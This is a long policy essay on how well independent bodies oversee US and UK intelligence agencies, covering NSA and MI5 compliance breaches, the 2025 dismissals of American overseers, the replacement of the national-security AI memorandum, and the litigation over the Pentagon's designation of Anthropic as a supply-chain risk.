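Legal limits restrain an agency only if someone independent of it can find out when staff exceed them. In the United States, this is the job of inspectors general, who audit government departments from inside, and of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the FISA Court and committees of Congress. In Britain, it is the job of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office approves warrants and inspects the agencies. These bodies have corrected serious breaches, sometimes within months of learning about them, but they have often learned about breaches years late. Since January 2025, several of the American bodies have also lost members or staff.

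### What an overseer needs

An effective overseer can examine an agency's records and systems without relying on the agency's summary of them. It is independent, so neither the agency nor the officials who direct the agency can dismiss its members for unwelcome findings. It has the technical skill to understand how a system stores, searches and analyzes data. It can also stop a practice and publish what it finds.

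The ratings below are rough judgments as of late 2026. "High" means a body can largely manage by itself, "medium" means it needs someone else's help or permission, and "low" means it mostly can't manage.

| Body | Access | Independence | Technical skill | Power to stop | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | High | Low (medium before 2025) | Medium | Low | Medium |
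| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | High | Low (medium before 2025) | Medium | Low | Medium |
| FISA Court and its outside advisers | Low | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Medium | High | Low | High, but slow | Low |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | High | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Medium | High | Low | High | Medium |

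The American bodies that can inspect an agency can't give it orders. For example, the Justice Department's inspector general advised the FBI to study the risks before letting supervisors who aren't lawyers approve searches for Americans. The FBI said it had no current plan to make that change but didn't rule it out. The recommendation was still outstanding in February 2026, and the inspector general could only list it as "open".

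The FISA Court can refuse to approve a whole program, but it sees little beyond what the government shows it. In 2015 Congress told the court to appoint outside advisers for new or significant legal questions, so that someone could argue against the government. Since 2024 the court has had to appoint at least one adviser for every annual review of Section 702, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.

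The advisers have had some effect, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The NSA searches Section 702 data to vet foreigners who apply to travel to the United States. It originally looked for links to terrorism, and since 2024 it has also looked for links to drug trafficking. In 2025 the advisers warned that collecting more data on drug trafficking would cause this vetting to expose more information about Americans. The government responded by tightening the limits on what the NSA could pass on.

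Congress also tried to strengthen its own oversight of the court. The 2024 law lets party leaders and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees attend hearings, or send up to two staff members each. The Justice Department's rules for these visits forbid note-taking, limit what observers can discuss with colleagues, and exclude them from parts of hearings that involve "protected information". Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, complained about the restrictions in November 2025.

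### The NSA's "about" collection

Under Section 702 the NSA took some messages directly from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic, a method it called "upstream" collection. Until 2017 these included messages "about" a target, which were neither to nor from a target but contained an identifier such as a target's e-mail address. Wheeler, in *The NSA's 12-Year Struggle to Follow the Law*, gives the example of an e-mail to someone in the United States with Osama bin Laden's phone number in the body. Such a message might reveal an unknown associate or come from a journalist.

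The equipment also picked up messages in bundles. If one message in a bundle mentioned a target, the NSA received them all, including some that Americans had sent to each other. In October 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found this part of the program unlawful. Judge John Bates estimated that upstream collection could bring in up to 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. The court allowed the collection to continue under stricter rules, one of which barred analysts from searching upstream data for Americans.

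The NSA's inspector general reviewed searches for Americans whom the agency had permission to monitor abroad, and found that analysts had included upstream data in them anyway. Lawfare quotes the finding that the problem was "widespread at all periods of review". The software contributed to the problem because it searched upstream data unless analysts remembered to exclude it. The court thought an "opt-in" would have worked better, according to emptywheel's *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's Lack of Candor Accusations* (2017). The FBI had the same kind of default until 2021.

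The court learned how serious the problem was only in October 2016, while it was considering the program's annual renewal. At a hearing on October 26, Judge Rosemary Collyer criticized the government for an institutional "lack of candor". The Week's *NSA has constricted its surveillance of Americans' emails and text messages* reports that the court delayed the renewal because of what it called "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". The court gave the government until January 31, 2017, to fix the problem, then extended the deadline to late April.

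The NSA (2017) announced on April 28 that it would stop "about" collection, the gathering of messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had never ruled that the technique was illegal in itself. The NSA gave it up, though it was useful, because the agency could not keep its analysts within the rules and the court would not renew the program until it did.

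Opinions differ on how well this reflects on the system. The Cipher Brief's *The NSA's Smart Play to Install a Greater Margin of Safety* treats the decision as sensible caution. Wheeler argues on the blog emptywheel that the searches were out of control by 2015 at the latest and that the NSA carried on for two more years. Wheeler also notes that the NSA still collects such messages overseas, outside Section 702. In 2018 Congress required the agency to give notice before resuming the practice under Section 702, and in 2024 it banned the practice under that section.

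### MI5's "ungoverned spaces"

British law requires MI5 to destroy every copy of intercepted material once there is no authorized reason to keep it. For years MI5 broke this rule in one of its main computer systems. The fullest account is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), which refers to the system only as a "technology environment". MI5 approved the system for restricted use in October 2010 despite high risks, including a lack of policies for managing it.

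After the Snowden leaks, the commissioner responsible for interception asked the agencies how they stored and deleted material. In December 2013 he told MI5 that it kept some material too long and deleted some inadequately, but that it would be "totally impractical" to demand major changes in the meantime. On November 18, 2014, an internal minute recorded that MI5 was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need. Eight days later a new commissioner inspected the agency, received a briefing on deletion and concluded that compliance was good. The tribunal found that MI5 had answered the commissioners' questions properly in this period.

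From 2016 the internal warnings became blunter. Staff described data as being in "ungoverned spaces" and compared much of the system to the "wild west". In March 2017 a paper acknowledged that MI5 could not assure outsiders that it was handling information legally. MI5 now accepts that it should have told the commissioner in 2016.

The Home Office, the ministry that supervises MI5, had some warning too. From December 2016 its quarterly reports on the agency listed a "red" risk that MI5 was breaking the law on handling information. Officials did not ask for details. The official responsible later explained that he had thought the risk register listed possible future problems rather than existing ones.

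In October 2018 MI5's board heard that the system was not handling data in line with the agency's legal obligations. A paper that month warned that the commissioner might refuse to authorize further warrants. Yet MI5 told the Home Office the same month that it no longer needed to brief the commissioner, because the risk had moved from red to amber. On January 24, 2019, MI5 decided to tell him. A week later its deputy head wrote to him that the new surveillance law had helped strengthen the agency's "culture of legal compliance", but did not mention the problem. The commissioner's office received notice on February 21.

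The commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, then sent inspectors in March. On April 5 he ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly held data unlawfully and that judges had approved warrants without knowing the true facts. He in effect put MI5 in "special measures", meaning that judges would probably refuse new warrants unless the agency could show it would handle the material lawfully. The home secretary told Parliament about the problem on May 9. By October inspectors had found the safeguards adequate, although MI5 had only begun to delete the old data.

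Fulford's threat worked within a few months, after four years of internal warnings had failed. His power over warrants may also have made MI5 slower to come forward, since its own papers show that it worried about losing them. The tribunal found no evidence that officers had tried to hide anything, but called the delay "a serious misjudgement".

The delay also affected a court case. In October 2016, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepted that better supervision had helped bring Section 94 collection into line with human-rights law. By then, MI5 had known for five months that there was a very high risk it was breaking the law. Privacy International has applied to reopen the case, after the tribunal found that MI5 had breached its duty of candour.

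### How long breaches lasted

In this table, "found" is when someone in government recognized a problem, and "corrected" is when the practice stopped or an overseer accepted the remedy. Several starting dates are approximate.

| Practice | Began | Found | Public | Corrected | Start to finding | Finding to public | Finding to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bulk data under Section 94 | 1998 | Not treated as a breach | Nov. 2015 | Nov. 2015 | – | – | – |
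| NSA bulk phone records under Section 215 | May 2006 | Not treated as a breach | June 2013 | Nov. 2015 | – | – | – |
| NSA phone "alert list" | May 2006 | Jan. 2009 | Sept. 2013 | March 2009 | 2 years 8 months | 4 years 8 months | 2 months |
| NSA searches of upstream data for Americans | Nov. 2011 at the earliest | 2015 | April 2017 | April 2017 | Up to 4 years | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 2 years |
| MI5 data handling | Nov. 2014 or earlier | Nov. 2014 | May 2019 | Oct. 2019 | Unknown | 4 years 6 months | 4 years 11 months |
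| Improper FBI searches under Section 702 | About 2016 | Oct. 2018 or earlier | Oct. 2019 | Sept. 2023 | About 2 years | 1 year or more | 4 years 11 months or more |
| FBI filter that left no record | 2014 | Aug. 2024 | Oct. 2025 or earlier | Feb. 2025 | About 10 years | Up to 14 months | 6 months |

The filter's ten years are debatable, because Congress first defined a "query" in 2018. Counting from then, the gap is about six years.

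The quickest corrections came in two cases where Justice Department lawyers spotted a specific fault and soon told the FISA Court. The government fixed both faults before the public knew of them, so secret oversight can work. MI5's failings lasted longer because it kept them from the commissioner. The FBI's improper searches took just as long to correct even though the court knew about them, because the court approved the program each year while the bureau tried one remedy after another.

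The two bulk programs stayed secret for years because officials considered them lawful and so saw no breach to report. The table also leaves out undiscovered breaches, which may have lasted even longer.

### The case that layered oversight works

The agencies say in their defense that several bodies oversee them and that they report most of their own mistakes. The NSA wrote in 2017 that when incidents occur, "we immediately report them to oversight bodies". The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board believe that Section 702 has had closer oversight than any comparable program in American history. Judges reviewed it every year, and each FBI search for an American went through one review beforehand and two afterward. From 2021 through 2024, the NSA and FBI followed the rules for choosing targets at least 99.8% of the time.

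This defense has much truth in it. Government employees found all five of the breaches in the table that anyone in government recognized as breaches. Many organizations would not have looked so hard, and an agency trying to deceive its overseers would not have written down as much as MI5 did.

But a high rate of self-reporting is weak evidence of how many breaches there are. *FISA Violations*, a critical summary of the program's record, points out that the FISA Court cannot independently check compliance and that its judges have repeatedly complained of late notice. If overseers learn of breaches mainly from the agency, most known breaches will be self-reported, however many go undetected. The NSA's claim to report "immediately" is also hard to reconcile with the October 2016 hearing.

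The layers of oversight are also less independent than they look. Suppose three reviewers each miss one breach in five. If they work from independent evidence, all three will miss only one breach in 125. If they all rely on the same log, and it leaves out one breach in five, all three will miss those breaches however careful they are. The FBI's filter created this kind of gap. Fulford's inspectors had an advantage because they examined MI5's system itself.

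### American overseers since January 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, the White House asked the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and Trump fired them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) adds that Trump also fired Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join their lawsuit over the firings. The board was left with one member, Beth Williams, and needs three for a quorum. It also lost the technical knowledge of Felten, a computer scientist.

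Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert list as a FISA Court judge, ruled the firings of LeBlanc and Felten unlawful on May 21, 2025, and ordered their reinstatement. He wrote that unlimited power to remove members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order that summer. It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

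On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot stop a president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision overruled a 1935 precedent on which many other independent boards had relied.

LeBlanc and Felten must first show that Congress meant to restrict removals from their board, because the law that created it does not expressly do so. They must then distinguish the board from the trade commission, perhaps by arguing that it reviews and advises but gives no orders. The case was still before the appeals court on November 13, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with them. The litigation has already taken up nearly a third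 of a member's six-year term.

The board's staff can still publish reports, but the loss of members matters. In 2023 a majority of three Democrats recommended requiring FISA Court approval for FBI searches for information about Americans, and two Republicans, including Williams, dissented. The staff's April 2026 report on Section 702 covered only changes since then, and no member other than Williams was there to add a dissent. The staff could produce the report only because the full board had approved the project in December 2024, a month before the firings.

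Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025, including the Pentagon's. Federal law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could dismiss them again after giving the required notice and reasons.

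The Department of Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints against the department, including its immigration agencies. In March 2025 the department moved to close the office and put nearly all of its roughly 150 employees on leave, saying the office had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department agreed to keep the office's legally required functions, with far fewer staff. It is unclear how many complaints the office can now investigate. The cuts came two months before ICE began using its face-recognition app, so people with complaints about scans had a much weaker office to turn to.

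### Deadlines as leverage

Congress can limit an agency's power without relying on any of these officials by adding a sunset clause, which makes the power expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. The agency then has to persuade a majority to vote for the power again, rather than keeping it by default. American surveillance law has had enough sunset clauses to compare their results.

| Year of decision | Power | What Congress did |
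|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Section 215 | Renewed it and required records to be "relevant" |
| 2010 and 2011 | Section 215 | Extended it unchanged |
| 2012 | Section 702 | Extended it unchanged |
| 2015 | Section 215 | Banned bulk collection and created the FISA Court's outside advisers |
| 2018 | Section 702 | Defined a "query", required records of searches for Americans and a court order to read some results |
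| 2020 | Section 215 | Let it expire |
| 2024 | Section 702 | Required approval and audits of FBI searches for Americans, banned "about" collection, and also widened the program |
| 2026 | Section 702 | Let it lapse |

The extensions of 2010 to 2012 came before the Snowden leaks. Every renewal since the leaks has brought new limits, though these vary in quality. The FBI apparently never used the 2018 court-order procedure, but the 2024 rules on approval and audits changed the daily work of staff.

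The main objection to deadlines is that they encourage alarmism. When a program is about to expire, its defenders can warn that anyone who votes no will be responsible for the next attack, and leaders can attach an extension to a bill that has to pass. In December 2023 Congress extended Section 702 for four months as part of the annual defense bill. Agencies can also use a renewal to ask for broader powers, as happened in 2024, when Congress widened the program.

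Deadlines can also become leverage in other disputes. *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 3 that Trump wanted the federal housing finance regulator to lead the top intelligence office. Senate Democrats warned that this could make an extension of Section 702 harder to pass, and the law lapsed nine days later. Who runs the intelligence agencies is a fair concern for Congress, but it has little to do with whether the rules for searches are right.

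Deadlines have these drawbacks, but Congress can act out of alarm without one, as it did when it passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Deadlines also prompt oversight bodies to publish information. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for example, issued their 2026 report specifically for the April deadline.

A narrower sunset clause could keep most of the leverage with less of the risk. For example, if the clause covered only the FBI's permission to search for Americans, legislators could let that permission lapse without ending the collection of foreigners' messages. They would also need an independent assessment several months before the vote, but the privacy board cannot vote to begin one until it has a quorum again.

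## Limits set by executive policy and by AI companies

Congress has passed few limits specific to AI, so what an agency may do with a frontier model depends largely on presidential policy and on the agency's contract with the model's supplier. Officials and companies can write detailed limits quickly, but they can drop them just as quickly. In 2026 President Trump replaced the main policy on AI in national security, and the Pentagon cut off a supplier that refused to drop its own limits.

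### The 2024 list of banned uses

Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), told the security agencies to adopt AI while protecting privacy, civil liberties and human rights. The memorandum predicted that shared, multi-purpose AI would do many jobs that had each needed a separate tool. Such systems are the easiest for agencies to put to new uses.

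The White House published the specific limits in a separate framework. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. Agencies also could not use it to infer someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone, or remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could not issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader.

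The framework allowed "high-impact" uses under extra conditions. These included tracking people in real time by their biometrics for police or military action, and classifying someone as a terrorist or other security threat. An agency had to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and keep people responsible for the results, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

These rules applied to each use of a system, not just to its purchase, which made them well suited to limiting mission creep. In the invented example at the start, a team moves from translating messages to asking a model which Americans sympathize with a foreign government. Under the framework, the new use would probably have counted as high-impact and required a new risk assessment, even though the agency already had the model and the messages.

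But the agencies mostly enforced the rules on themselves, and some of the wording left room for evasion. The ban on tracking people "solely" for exercising their rights would not stop an official who could name a second reason. Homeland Security already gives such a reason when it says that people filming its officers may be obstructing them.

### What replaced it

On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum has no list of prohibited or high-impact uses. It bars security agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance.

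NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because the law already forbids it. The word "unauthorized" could restrict more, since a use can be legal and still go beyond what an agency has permission to do. If taken seriously, it would come close to a ban on mission creep. But NSPM-11 doesn't define the word or specify who must give the authorization, so an office head's approval might be enough.

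Opinions differ on how much the change matters. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that agencies now have almost no instructions for protecting people's rights. It also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although American law protects many noncitizens too. The same passage requires agencies to respect the Constitution, so the wording may have little legal effect, but staff could take it as a reason to be less careful with permanent residents.

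Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents the more favorable views of two former officials. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, because both memoranda make people in the chain of command responsible for what AI does. He doubts whether this White House will carry out the policy, since accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks on their own power. The dismissals of inspectors general and privacy board members in 2025 make this a serious concern.

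The administration justified the change on grounds of speed and resilience. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* said that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The concern about dependence is well founded, as the Pentagon's difficulty in removing one company's model soon showed.

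NSPM-11 also encourages agencies to reuse AI systems. Where possible, a system that one agency adapts should be available to others for "multiple missions", and the intelligence and defense agencies had 120 days to begin setting up shared exchanges of data and models. Reuse saves money and avoids duplicate work, but it also lets an agency start a new use without a purchase, and so without the questions that come up during one. The White House has withdrawn the framework under which those questions would have come up at the point of use.

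Several documents were due within 90 days, by September 3, including an updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a policy on AI in national-security systems and a classified annex. NSPM-11 doesn't require agencies to publish the policy, so new limits on surveillance could be in force without the public knowing what they are. As is usual for presidential directives, no one can sue to enforce the memorandum.

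The president had the authority to replace NSM-25 and did so openly, so the replacement was not itself mission creep. EPIC alleges that Homeland Security was less open in 2025, when its directive on face recognition disappeared from the department's website. But withdrawing a policy openly removes its protections just as completely, and the 2024 framework lasted less than 20 months.

### Rules for civilian agencies

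Outside national security, agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. In it, the Trump administration kept the category of high-impact uses, which covers cases where an AI system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and give affected people a way to appeal. A chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

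The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using systems that did not comply. This grace period allowed ICE officers to use Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, while Homeland Security's inventory listed the required safeguards as unfinished. The inventory at least made the gap visible, which a classified policy would not have done.

Under NSPM-11, the new security policy is to match the civilian rules as closely as is "appropriate". If officials read this instruction broadly, the policy could restore review of individual uses at the security agencies.

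### From a $200 million contract to a ban

An agency has tested Anthropic's contract limits more severely than any others. The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defense agencies have used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

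Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its ordinary ones. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force.

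In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Such a clause lets the department use a model for any legal purpose, even one that the supplier's usual policy prohibits.

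Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he objected that the model was not yet reliable enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

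Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified it as the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

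Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating the company as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential to it in the second.

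Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The talks still continued, and on March 4, the day the company received formal notice of the designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

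The Pentagon also found it hard to stop using Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that Central Command still relied on the model through Project Maven during the strikes on Iran, because Claude was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. The article adds that Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label. Claude's continued use supports the administration's worry about dependence on one supplier, but it also makes it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage.

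### Two laws and two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws with different definitions of "supply chain risk".

| | Trial court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national-security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
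| Conduct covered | Sabotage, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | No retaliation; the Pentagon acted because of a refused contract term |

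In California, Judge Rita Lin first issued an injunction against what she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* recounts her observation that a company using Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not be a defense contractor under Hegseth's order. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin considered the evidence for the designation thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the public announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company had shown, without contradiction, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.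 Lin accepted that the department can choose its suppliers freely, but not that it can punish a supplier across the economy for criticizing its views.

Michael then announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because the designation under the 2018 law was a matter for the appeals court.

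### The majority and the dissent

A month later the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned as follows:

1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works so as to deny its function.
2. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these have stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested.
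3. The company's good motives are irrelevant. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
4. Anthropic has no remote off switch, but the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one in training.
5. The question about the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

The majority also held that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

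Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" must also mean something deceptive and hostile, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not write the law to cover a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions, even if the government dislikes them. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national-security threat.

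The majority's reasoning is strongest on the fourth point, because a buyer that depends on a model has an interest in how the supplier will train the next one, and nobody can test for every refusal in advance. But the two disputed limits were contract terms, and Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically. The refusals in her record came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

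The second point is also too broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and if that is manipulation, the secretary could designate almost any of them. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic makes a similar objection in its October 13 petition for a rehearing by the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

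The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the case, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

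For now, a company may write limits into a contract, and the ruling does not let the Pentagon force it to sell without them. But insisting on a limit can cost a supplier much more than the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

### What other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, then amended the contract in early March after criticism that the surveillance terms were too weak. The wording OpenAI published prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, explicitly including deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. This addresses part of Anthropic's concern, because agencies generally treat buying such data as lawful.

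The words "intentional" and "deliberate" leave a gap in the contract's prohibition on surveillance. If an agency uses a model to read Americans' messages that it collected incidentally, it could argue that the surveillance is not intentional. The contract also ties the prohibition to existing law, so the government could read it as no broader than that law.

OpenAI's terms were easier to enforce than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff, which would let it detect and block some forbidden uses. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores recorded by a monitor in Claude Gov, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from the customer, a contractor or the press.

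In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet describes the agreements only briefly and mentions no limits on use. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so these probably include it. A company could still negotiate further terms, as OpenAI did, but it would know what happened to Anthropic.

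The clearest case of a supplier enforcing a limit involves Microsoft and the Israeli military. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In September, Microsoft said it had found evidence in its business records that supported parts of the report, and that it had switched off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

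This took about seven weeks, much less time than most courts or inspectors have needed. But Microsoft acted on information from journalists. Its own earlier review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms, and the company said it does not look at what customers store. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the first article, so the surveillance may have continued after Microsoft ended its part in it.

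| Supplier and customer | Main surveillance limit | How the supplier could learn of a breach | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Pentagon | No mass surveillance of Americans | From the customer, contractors or the press | Object, sue or stop supplying new models |
| OpenAI, Pentagon | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | Its own filters and cleared staff | Block requests or end the contract |
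| Microsoft, Israeli military | No mass surveillance of civilians | Business records and press reports | Switch off services, as it did |

NSPM-11 now requires American agencies to prevent suppliers from doing what Microsoft did. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that security personnel depend on. According to the White House fact sheet, the rule applies to changes made without prior approval, so filters the government accepts in advance, such as OpenAI's, could probably stay. But a supplier that discovers an abuse could not count on being able to switch the system off.

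NSPM-11 backs this rule by directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they report to two White House advisers but not to Congress. It is unclear whether a purely contractual limit breaks the rule, since it doesn't give the supplier any means of disabling anything, but few companies will want to test this.

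### The case for leaving lawful uses to governments

Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military decisions. A less heated version of the Pentagon's argument has four premises:

1. Voters can remove the officials who decide how the government uses force and surveillance, but not the executives of an AI company.
2. Congress and the courts have already decided what is lawful.
3. A supplier that adds its own limits overrides those decisions, and uncertainty about what the limits mean could endanger an operation.
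4. The government cannot easily build a frontier model of its own, so a few companies could impose their views on it.

The first premise is largely true, and it matters even to people who like Anthropic's two limits. Another company might refuse to let an agency investigate its business partners, or add a limit to please a foreign market. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the point without disputing Anthropic's freedom to criticize the government or decline its business. He objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

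The second premise is much weaker. Often only the agency's own lawyers have decided that a use is lawful, sometimes in secret. Because the FISA Court had approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, the program would have counted as lawful under an "any lawful use" clause for years before an appeals court rejected it.

On the third premise, a limit that both sides agree to in advance is different from a veto in the middle of a battle. The government routinely accepts conditions in contracts, and it can buy elsewhere. Anthropic weakened its own position if, as Michael says, it proposed that commanders call the company to request exceptions, because that would have made an executive part of the decision. A fixed prohibition, or an exception that only a named government official can grant, would avoid this problem.

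The fourth premise supports arguments on both sides. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as depending on technology that it did not design and cannot replicate. That dependence is a good reason to use several suppliers, as NSPM-11 requires. But once an agency has several, one company's refusal matters less, and the case for punishing that company is weaker.

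### The case for suppliers' limits

Anthropic's argument about surveillance also has four premises:

1. Frontier models make new kinds of surveillance possible, such as combining scattered lawful records into a profile of almost anyone.
2. Legislatures and courts respond years later.
3. In the meantime, "lawful" permits uses that the public has never approved.
4. The company that makes a model can withhold it from those uses until the law catches up.

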